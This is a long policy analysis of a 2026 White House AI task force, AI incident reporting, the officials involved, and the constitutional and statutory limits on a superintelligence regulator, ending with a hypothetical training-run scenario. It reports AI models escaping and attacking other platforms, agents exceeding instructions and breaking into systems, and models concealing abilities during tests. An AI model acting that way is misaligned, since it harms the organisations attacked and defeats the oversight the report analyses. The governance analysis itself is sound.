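At the meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026). A 2015 law that already protected companies when they shared information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

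THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that nothing announced by 30 November specified who must report, what would trigger a report or how soon it would be due. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a short item from a software vendor, says that the Force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. That would be a bigger step than the fuller accounts describe.

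The administration has a reasonable case for doing without a rule. A candid report sets out what failed and when the engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Companies threatened with penalties may therefore define incidents narrowly and let their lawyers write the reports. Voluntary systems can also start sooner. Anthropic reported the visa applications without waiting for a law, and on 16 September, a month before the Force first met, OpenAI had published its own framework for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. That framework covers cases in which nobody was harmed, which many legal duties to report would miss.

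But voluntary disclosure has been patchy. After the July escape, in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only because independent researchers had found out. Outsiders can't tell how many others remain undisclosed.

A legal duty wouldn't solve this by itself either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that California already requires companies to report some incidents, yet state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but European rules don't require an independent investigation. A good American rule would need to set a lower threshold than California's and have someone outside the company investigate serious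 cases. The Force could draft that rule, but only Congress could give it much legal weight.

The Force's work with infrastructure companies is harder because CISA, the agency already responsible for working with them, has no seat on it. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said the Force could stumble for this reason. CISA can still contribute from outside, as it did to the October guidance, but its officials aren't there when members decide what to ask of companies.

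### Ferguson as adviser and investigator

Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's three vice chairs, also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The investigation follows a series of incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' systems.

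The Force can't punish a company, but its warnings carry more weight because Ferguson, one of the people behind them, runs an enforcement agency. He also knows things about the companies that few White House advisers would.

A reporting system depends on companies volunteering bad news early, but a company that tells the Force about a failure may be giving evidence to the head of the agency investigating it. American aviation avoids this conflict by having NASA, which can't punish pilots, collect their confidential safety reports. Michael is also not an ideal person to receive companies' reports, because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year.

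The investigation of METR could also affect outside testing. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to let independent outsiders assess their safety processes, and few organisations have the skill to do that. If evaluators expect to be investigated too, some may take on less work or put less in writing. That doesn't justify exempting them from the law, but Ferguson could withdraw from either the investigation or the Force's work on incidents, and the Force could promise that the FTC would not see confidential reports without a separate legal demand.

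### Wiles is replaced

On 6 November Trump replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff with Stephen Miller, a longtime adviser best known for his work on immigration. Wiles had been settling disputes between departments over AI since about March.

The Force still reported to the chief of staff's office, now under Miller, and met again six days later. Wiles's informal role was harder to pass on, because it depended on Trump's confidence in her and on department heads bringing her their problems. The Information described a "void" on AI and cyber policy that the White House was moving to fill. A month after the change, PYMNTS's *White House AI Approach Leaves Tech World Uncertain* (2026) reported that her departure had left the technology industry worried about the administration's approach.

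The industry's worry suggests that companies had relied on Wiles personally, and that the Force had not yet become the office they turned to instead. She had helped reopen contact with Anthropic in April. The worry is not strong evidence that policy got worse, since companies may simply miss an official who took their calls.

Cairncross was the next to leave, on 19 November. *Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before January. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) added that Miller had reportedly pushed for his exit, arguing that he lacked the credentials for the job. Both accounts may be true. Cairncross had no formal experience in cyber security before Trump nominated him.

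Early reports named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting National Cyber Director. Within days Clayton took the job instead, until the Senate could confirm Davies, according to *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026). Clayton was now Director of National Intelligence, chair of the Force and acting National Cyber Director, so he held both of the offices whose heads were meant to lead the working group on the accord.

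The events of these few weeks suggest that when a post rests on one person, defining it in writing protects the work more than the holder. No document described Wiles's role, and her departure left an immediate gap. The Force had a charter and several leaders, and it carried on. An Act of Congress established the cyber director's post and the Senate had confirmed him, but he still lost the job because a president can dismiss the holder. The law preserved the office, though, and Trump needs the Senate's consent for a permanent successor.

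More of that work now depends on Clayton. A former CISA official said in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) that the change could give him more influence over cyber security and concentrate authority in the White House. That could be useful for a while, since one person can now compare intelligence about foreign hackers with reports of AI incidents at home, but three posts would fall vacant at once if he left.

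Sabin's other sources were harsher. "We have no cyber leadership team in place", said a former senior cyber official, who blamed constant turnover since Trump's first term. CISA didn't have a confirmed director either, and senators of both parties opposed Trump's nominee. The timing was poor because the country had just been through a nationwide halt to flights, a failure of Microsoft's email service and a disruption to the NSA's classified network. Officials said there was no sign of a coordinated attack.

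The White House replied that it was taking a "whole-of-government approach" and cited the Force and Davies's nomination as proof that it took cyber security seriously. Davies has run security at Unilever, which makes her better qualified on paper than Cairncross was. CISA was also hiring again after heavy staff losses. About 400 candidates were going through hiring or security checks, and there were plans for at least 600 more. If those people arrive, they may do more for the country's defences than another coordinator would.

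### An industry body with a government overseer

On 7 October Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, gave the Force its most detailed advice in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. Nguyen expected Clayton to let the six companies that signed the accord set up a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes standards for its own members. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers. Clayton oversaw it when he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission.

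Nguyen thinks self-regulation can work, but not if the six companies alone decide what safety means. He would add several checks:

- a national laboratory or federally funded research centre would help decide what to measure, so that security agencies had a say;
- banks, health-care companies, government laboratories and public interest groups would join the body and advise on standards;
- members whose advice the body rejected could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer;
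- allies could comment through institutions such as Britain's AI Security Institute;
- the Force and the industry body would agree how to notify the government of major incidents.

He expects companies left to themselves to measure three things: whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how well people can control it. Nguyen calls this list narrow. He is right about AI in general, because the list leaves out privacy and child safety, but it is quite a good list for superintelligence. The overseer would need to keep the other subjects from displacing these three.

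Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, notes that Nguyen also covers dialogue with China and the security of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both issues involve people outside the six companies. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies, and an American industry body has no authority over Chinese developers.

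The comparison with finance also has a weak point. The financial body can discipline brokers because the law requires nearly all of them to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its rules. Without such a law, an AI company could ignore Nguyen's overseer or leave when a standard became expensive, and the overseer could hear complaints but couldn't make the company act on them. Nguyen allows for this by suggesting that the Force consider whether the government needs new powers as a backstop.

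An October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which once proposed Elon Musk as a special adviser on AI, would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An official preparing for superintelligence would need this information more than almost any other, because a company could use a powerful model to build its successor long before releasing either. Incident reports wouldn't reveal this if nothing went wrong.

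### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require frontier companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

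Amodei's proposed delay addresses the danger that AI will improve itself faster than people can check it. If each new model speeds up work on its successor, the time available for testing shrinks just as the models become harder to understand. A fixed delay would give evaluators some of that time back. Unlike the 90-day review in Romney's 2024 bill, it would cover a model's use inside the company. Amodei opposes a general pause, and companies could presumably keep selling existing models during the delay.

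A 90-day delay is of little value if the government has too few testers to examine the model. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", and companies might release several smaller improvements in a row to stay below the threshold.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that an established company was asking for rules that would suit it. Amodei has a large interest in the outcome. Anthropic is one of the few companies that can already afford extensive testing, and it had filed in October to sell shares to the public, according to Hoefer's article. New rules can protect a market leader from smaller rivals and reassure investors who worry about accidents.

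The wait would also fall hardest on companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and competitors a few months behind could use the time to catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Musk, had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support shows that the concern isn't limited to one company, but it doesn't settle Sacks's objection, because all four men run established developers. Sacks isn't impartial either, as he and his firm kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while he was czar.

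The details of a law would be a better test of regulatory capture than anyone's motives. Rules that applied only to the most powerful models would spare most start-ups, and a government tester with its own staff would depend less on the companies. Anthropic has also proposed a bill that would in effect let only the Commerce Department stop a model, and only with 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Such a high threshold would mostly spare small companies. It would also exclude the visa applications and the false police tip, so the government would need another way to respond to early signs of trouble.

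The administration prefers self-regulation, which also risks capture. Six companies writing their own standards have at least as much opportunity to favour themselves as six companies lobbying Congress, where opponents can testify and legislators vote in public. Sacks's argument is therefore a stronger case for writing safeguards against capture into a law than for having no law.

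## Authority, mandate and accountability: what the law allows such a post to do

Dario Amodei's plan to let the government block risky training would need an Act of Congress, as would almost any superintelligence post that could give orders to a company. A president can appoint an adviser without anyone's approval, but the power to command a private business has to come from a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped Harry Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Because Truman lacked that power himself, he could not have delegated it to an aide.

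### Who may give a binding order

Once Congress creates a power, the Appointments Clause of the Constitution limits who can use it. The president appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president, the courts or a department head appoint "inferior" officers without a Senate vote. The clause does not cover ordinary employees. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises "significant authority" under federal law.

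The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about the Federal Election Commission. Members of Congress had chosen several of the commissioners, and the Appointments Clause doesn't let them choose officers. The Court let the commission keep collecting, investigating and publishing information, because people who aren't officers can do that. But the commissioners, as then appointed, could not make rules, decide which candidates qualified for public money or sue people who broke election law.

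An unconfirmed superintelligence adviser would face much the same limits. The adviser could receive incident reports, commission studies and publish the findings, but couldn't write a binding safety standard or fine a company that ignored one.

An official can count as an officer without having much power. In *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the commission's in-house judges were officers because they took testimony, ran trials and ruled on evidence. An official who heard companies' objections to a safety test would probably need a proper appointment for the same reason. If the appointment were flawed, a court could order a new hearing, so a company facing a ban would have good reason to look for flaws.

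The Supreme Court has held that some experts who work only occasionally are not officers: a surgeon who examined pensioners only when called upon (1879) and a merchant who valued particular imported goods (1890). A superintelligence office could therefore bring in outside scientists to test one model without formally appointing each of them.

Whether the Senate must confirm the official depends mainly on who supervises them. Someone who answers only to the president, such as the head of a regulator outside every department, is a principal officer and needs confirmation. Congress could avoid that slow process by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the person who halts training runs, as long as the secretary could reverse the decision. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that no Senate-confirmed superior could review patent judges' rulings.

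Lawsuits over Elon Musk's role at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump created by executive order in January 2025, raise the question of whether a president can avoid these rules by giving orders through someone who has no formal power. The states and nonprofit groups that sued say Musk, a temporary employee, told agencies to cancel grants and dismiss staff. The government replied that the clause didn't apply because Musk held no office established by law.

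In March 2026 Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let that part of the case, *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, continue. She contrasted the head of DOGE with an adviser who "counsels the President and then communicates the President's decisions". The ruling doesn't establish what Musk did, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause covers someone who uses significant power without holding a post that Congress created or authorised.

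An adviser can lawfully have this kind of influence. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted layoffs that an unappointed staff member had planned, because a properly appointed official had the final say. The arrangement is lawful only if that official is really free to reject the adviser's plan.

The "pay czar" of 2009, a lawyer named Kenneth Feinberg, tested this boundary. Congress had given the Treasury Secretary power over executive pay at bailed-out companies, but Feinberg made the decisions. The former judge Michael McConnell argued that those decisions had no legal force, because only an officer could use such a power. Point of Order's *Is the Pay Czar Unconstitutional?* (2009) called the argument "very powerful". The objection would have been much weaker if the secretary had personally approved each decision. A superintelligence adviser could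 likewise propose decisions for a cabinet secretary to approve, provided that Congress had first given the secretary the relevant power.

### Who can question the adviser

The federal trial court in Washington has twice rejected the claim that Congress can't force a president's close advisers to testify. The cases concerned Harriet Miers, George W. Bush's former White House counsel, and Don McGahn, who held the same job under Trump. Both times the court said that a former aide must appear when a committee issues a subpoena, and may then decline to answer particular questions by claiming executive privilege.

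The committees won the argument, but Miers and McGahn each testified about two years after the subpoena, on negotiated terms, when the president they had served was out of office. Congress can also ask the Justice Department to prosecute a witness who stays away, but the department answers to the same president. AI companies release new models every few months, so testimony two years late is of little use for oversight. A statute that requires the official to appear, as the drug control law does, would at least remove the argument that the job is purely confidential.

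A written mandate from the president would make the post accountable only to the president. Trump's AI orders, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, end with a clause saying they create no right enforceable in court against the government. If an order told an adviser to warn Congress about dangerous models and the adviser didn't, only the president could enforce it.

### Records and open meetings

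The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but it doesn't cover the president's immediate staff or White House units that only advise and assist the president. The D.C. Circuit's *Katherine Anne Meyer v. George Bush* (1993) is the leading case on which units are exempt. It concerned Ronald Reagan's Task Force on Regulatory Relief, which Vice President Bush chaired and whose members included several cabinet secretaries.

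The court considered how closely the task force worked with the president, what power he had delegated to it, and whether it had a self-contained structure. The task force borrowed its staff from the budget office. It could guide the budget director and settle disputes with agencies, or take those disputes to Reagan. The majority decided that its cabinet members were acting as the equivalent of presidential assistants, so its records were exempt. Judge Patricia Wald dissented, concluding that the task force had much more independent power than the majority thought. In a later case, *Sweetland v. Walters*, the court explained that the task force had lacked "substantial independent authority to direct executive branch officials".

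The Super Intelligence Force is also a group of senior officials with no power of its own over agencies, so a court would probably exempt its records. But its chair, Jay Clayton, runs an office outside the White House, which might make the group seem less like presidential staff.

Journalists could still get some documents from the members' own agencies. In the *Meyer* case, the government conceded that a letter from the budget office belonged to that office and not to the task force, so the Act applied to it. But the budget office could withhold the letter as part of its internal deliberations. Other exemptions protect classified information and companies' trade secrets, which make up most of what a superintelligence office would want to know.

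A superintelligence office with more independent power would be more open to the public, because the Freedom of Information Act would be more likely to cover it. The Act covered the White House science office of the 1960s because the office evaluated federal programmes independently, and the Council on Environmental Quality because it could issue rules that bound agencies. The Council of Economic Advisers had a nearly identical statute but no such power, and was exempt. A statute alone doesn't settle whether the Act covers an office. A trial judge ruled in 1995 that it covered the National Security Council, but the U.S. Court of Appeals reversed that decision the next year. If Congress wants the public to see a superintelligence office's records, it should say so in the law that creates the office.

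The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires committees that advise the president or an agency to announce their meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and include a fair balance of views, though they can close a meeting to discuss secrets. The Act doesn't apply to a group made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, so the Force can meet in private.

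The Force can probably invite company executives as well. The appeals court in Washington ruled in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Under that ruling, lobbyists could attend every meeting and speak at length without triggering the Act. The president's science council does have outside members, so its report on AI risk, which the Force requested, should be discussed more publicly than the Force's own work.

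The Act also lets Clayton, as Director of National Intelligence (DNI), exempt a committee that his office sets up or uses if he decides that it can't comply for reasons of national security. An expert panel on superintelligence would therefore be easier to keep secret under the DNI than under the science adviser. Secrecy is sensible for some subjects, such as how to steal a model's weights, but it would also keep the public from seeing any debate about whether companies should slow down.

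### Conflicts of interest

A criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. It also covers temporary staff, who can keep an outside salary but still can't work on matters that would affect what they own. It doesn't cover informal advisers who aren't government employees, which is a good reason to make any adviser an employee.

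The official who made the appointment can waive the conflict-of-interest rule after deciding that the interest is too small to affect the employee's judgement. For members of advisory committees, the official only has to decide that the need for their services outweighs the conflict. David Sacks received two waivers as AI czar. Only the Justice Department, not competitors or citizens, can sue to enforce the rule, so the president's appointees decide both whether to grant a waiver and whether to punish a breach.

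Congress could write a stricter rule for a superintelligence post, requiring the official to sell all holdings in AI companies and their main suppliers, and to publish any waiver before it took effect. That would deter some good candidates, but this seems acceptable because the official might one day have to decide whether a company's most valuable project goes ahead.

### An intelligence chief with a domestic job

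Clayton's main job falls under a separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence*, which makes the DNI the head of the intelligence community and the president's principal adviser on "intelligence matters related to the national security". Under the same section, the DNI's office may not be part of the Executive Office of the President, and the DNI may not also run the CIA or another intelligence agency. The second ban doesn't cover chairing a White House task force.

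The president may give the DNI extra duties, but a 2022 amendment narrowed these from "such other functions" to "such other intelligence-related functions", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence*. Since December 2024, the director has also had to notify the intelligence committees immediately, in writing, of any such assignment.

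If leading the Force is intelligence-related, Clayton owed the committees written notice in October. If it isn't, the DNI's statute doesn't authorise it, and Clayton leads the Force only as an adviser the president picked. The committees could find out which view the White House takes by asking for the notice.

The difference would matter more if the Force gained binding powers. In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court allowed military officers to serve as judges without a second appointment, partly because judging was germane to the military jobs for which the Senate had already confirmed them. A company could argue that regulating American software developers isn't germane to running spy agencies, and that Clayton would need a new Senate vote.

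The DNI currently has little power to collect information on American companies. The director can manage the collection and analysis of national intelligence, on which Congress spent $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But federal law treats an American company much like an American citizen for these purposes, and Section 702, the best-known surveillance power, covers only foreigners abroad. Clayton can read what a company volunteers, but he can't order the National Security Agency to find out what the company is training. He also can't spend intelligence money on any purpose he likes, so the Force still has no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

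In December 2025 Congress also repealed the DNI's powers to transfer staff between agencies and to set up new national intelligence centres, either of which would have helped in building a team on advanced AI. Clayton's predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term trends including technology. When senators asked Clayton to restore it, he promised only to keep reviewing how well the DNI's office worked, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026).

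There is still a good case for Clayton. The law requires national intelligence to be "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", and no statute requires that of a White House czar. If a model helped foreign hackers or escaped onto foreign servers, the DNI would be among the first officials to know. As a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, Clayton has also spent years working on what companies must disclose and when. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that early reviews in Washington were mostly positive and that the Force was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly.

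The main objection is that the job threatens that same objectivity. An intelligence chief is supposed to tell the president what is happening without defending a policy. As head of the Force, Clayton recommends AI policy, and he also supplies the intelligence the president uses to judge whether that policy is working. If the Force advised against restrictions and his analysts later found that models were becoming uncontrollable, he would have to report that his own advice had been wrong. The job also undoes much of the separation from the White House that Congress gave the DNI in 2004.

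Civil liberties are another concern. Before Clayton was confirmed, the committee's chairman asked him to direct the agencies to monitor "agents of foreign propaganda" who stir up opposition to AI data centres. Clayton agreed, and also promised to protect Americans' First Amendment rights. Foreign governments may well run such campaigns, but many Americans have their own reasons for opposing data centres or wanting AI development to slow down. They might be less willing to speak frankly to a task force led by the official who agreed to the monitoring.

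An intelligence chief seems a decent choice to gather warnings about superintelligence but a poor one to write rules for American companies. Most of the legal difficulties would disappear if Clayton supplied intelligence to the Force and someone else chaired it.

### What should trigger the official's powers

A law that gave an official power over superintelligence would have to specify which systems it covered. The government's current definition of Super Intelligence is far too broad. A definition that required a system to beat the best people at nearly all intellectual work would be too narrow. A company could point to some task that its model did badly and say that the law didn't apply yet, so the official would gain jurisdiction at about the time that jurisdiction stopped being useful. The law therefore needs an earlier trigger that someone can check.

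One option is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The Romney and Hawley-Blumenthal bills both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. For most language models, a common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. The company can calculate this before training starts, so a compute trigger gives the official advance notice more reliably than any other available option.

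But compute measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would be far below the threshold and just as dangerous. Companies could also improve an existing model after training, or run thousands of copies of it together, without another large training run. A fixed threshold therefore gives companies a reason to stay just under it, and it also covers some large but harmless models.

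Another option is tested capability, which is how Order 14409 identifies models with dangerous cyber skills. This directly measures what people care about. But testers need a model that is at least partly trained, and by then the company may already be using it. Tests can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for, or that the model conceals because it recognises the test. And a company that runs its own tests has little reason to try hard to find an ability that would bring in the government.

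The law could also leave the decision to an official's judgement, which handles surprises best. If the law had required a particular score on a particular test in June 2026, officials might have been unable to respond to a new kind of jailbreak. But the shutdown that month showed that officials who rely on judgement can act too hastily. They are at least as likely to act too late, because an official who must personally decide to stop a popular company's project may keep asking for more evidence.

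The law would also need to set some standard, because the Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has accepted principles as vague as "the public interest", so a statute about loss of human control would probably meet that test. Published criteria would still help the official, because a judge is more likely to uphold a decision that applies them than one based on alarm.

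The triggers work better in combination. A compute threshold could require a company to notify the government, which is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless. Test results could then start a formal review. Officials could act on their own judgement only in emergencies, and would have to give written reasons and issue orders that expire after a few weeks. These triggers don't cover what a company does with a model internally, so the law would need to separately require companies to report when AI takes over a large share of their own research.

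### An invented case: three days before a training run

In a hypothetical case, an AI company tells the government on Monday morning that an unreleased model now does most of the company's research. The company plans to start a much larger training run, which the model helped design, on Thursday morning. Nothing has gone wrong so far, and the company hasn't broken any law.

The table lists three officials who could be put in charge. The adviser's authority would rest only on the president's confidence. The director's would come from a statute modelled on the drug control law and would include budget review. The regulator's would come from a statute that covers large training runs and allows a temporary halt.

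| Question | Adviser | Statutory director | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand facts? | Nobody can from the company; agencies share what the president tells them to | The director, from agencies; the company can refuse | The regulator, from the company, with fines for refusal |
| Who can order a delay? | Nobody, unless another agency has a power that fits | Nobody, but the director can threaten agencies' spending | The regulator, for as long as the law allows |
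| Who informs Congress? | The president decides | The director, through reports and required testimony | The regulator, by a deadline in the law |
| Who can be taken to court? | The adviser, mainly for acting without authority | The director, over misuse of budget or other legal powers | The regulator, over the halt order |

The adviser can call the chief executive and may learn a great deal, since the company chose to report. The adviser can also ask government testers to visit, but they can go only if the company invites them. The president might then ask the company for a delay, and it could well agree, because few chief executives want a public quarrel with the president. If the company refuses, the adviser has no other options.

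Another agency could use its own powers. The Commerce Department might send a letter under export law barring foreign staff from working with the model, as it did in June, but American staff could still start the run on time. If the adviser told the company not to train the model, the company could ignore the order or ask a judge to declare it void. Congress might learn about the episode from the press.

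A statutory director starts with better information, because the law entitles the director to whatever the agencies know, except perhaps what the intelligence agencies know, since the drug law mostly leaves them out. The director can also brief congressional committees without the president's permission, and senators can then publicly pressure an AI company.

Budget review would hardly help by Thursday. The director could tell the Pentagon that next year's AI budget is inadequate, but that would have no effect for about twelve months. A notice restricting how agencies spend their AI money would work faster, and would affect the company if it had large government contracts. But the company could sue, arguing that Congress gave the director control over federal spending to carry out a strategy, not to punish a lawful training run. The director is otherwise in a stronger position than the adviser,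 but is no better able to act against the training run this week.

The regulator demands the company's research logs, test results and training plan on Monday afternoon. Testers spend Tuesday trying to find out how much of the work the model does without human checks and whether anyone has examined its design for the new run. On Wednesday the regulator orders a 30-day delay, gives written reasons and notifies Congress.

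That evening the company asks a federal judge to suspend the order. The judge has to weigh the company's chance of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest, probably overnight and partly on secret evidence. If the judge suspends the order, training starts on Thursday as planned. Congress could reduce that risk by keeping a short halt in force while a court reviews it and requiring the court to decide within days. The company would lose up to a month to its competitors even if the regulator was wrong, so the law should keep the first halt brief and make each extension harder to justify.

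The courts would be much less help if the regulator did nothing. A company that receives a halt order has an obvious injury and a specific decision to challenge. People who fear the training run will end badly usually have neither, and in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) the Supreme Court said judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Lawsuits would therefore make a regulator more reluctant to stop companies, and would very rarely push it to stop a training run that might be dangerous. Congress could balance this by requiring the regulator to explain any decision to let such a run go ahead to the intelligence and commerce committees within a few days.

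All three officials depended on the company telling them voluntarily and allowing three days for a response. Another company could have started the run without telling anyone, and the regulator would not have known to use its power to halt it. A law requiring 30 days' notice of any training run above a set size would help even an adviser, who would have time to arrange tests and persuade the president to call. It would help the regulator more, because testers can learn far more about a model in a month than in a day.
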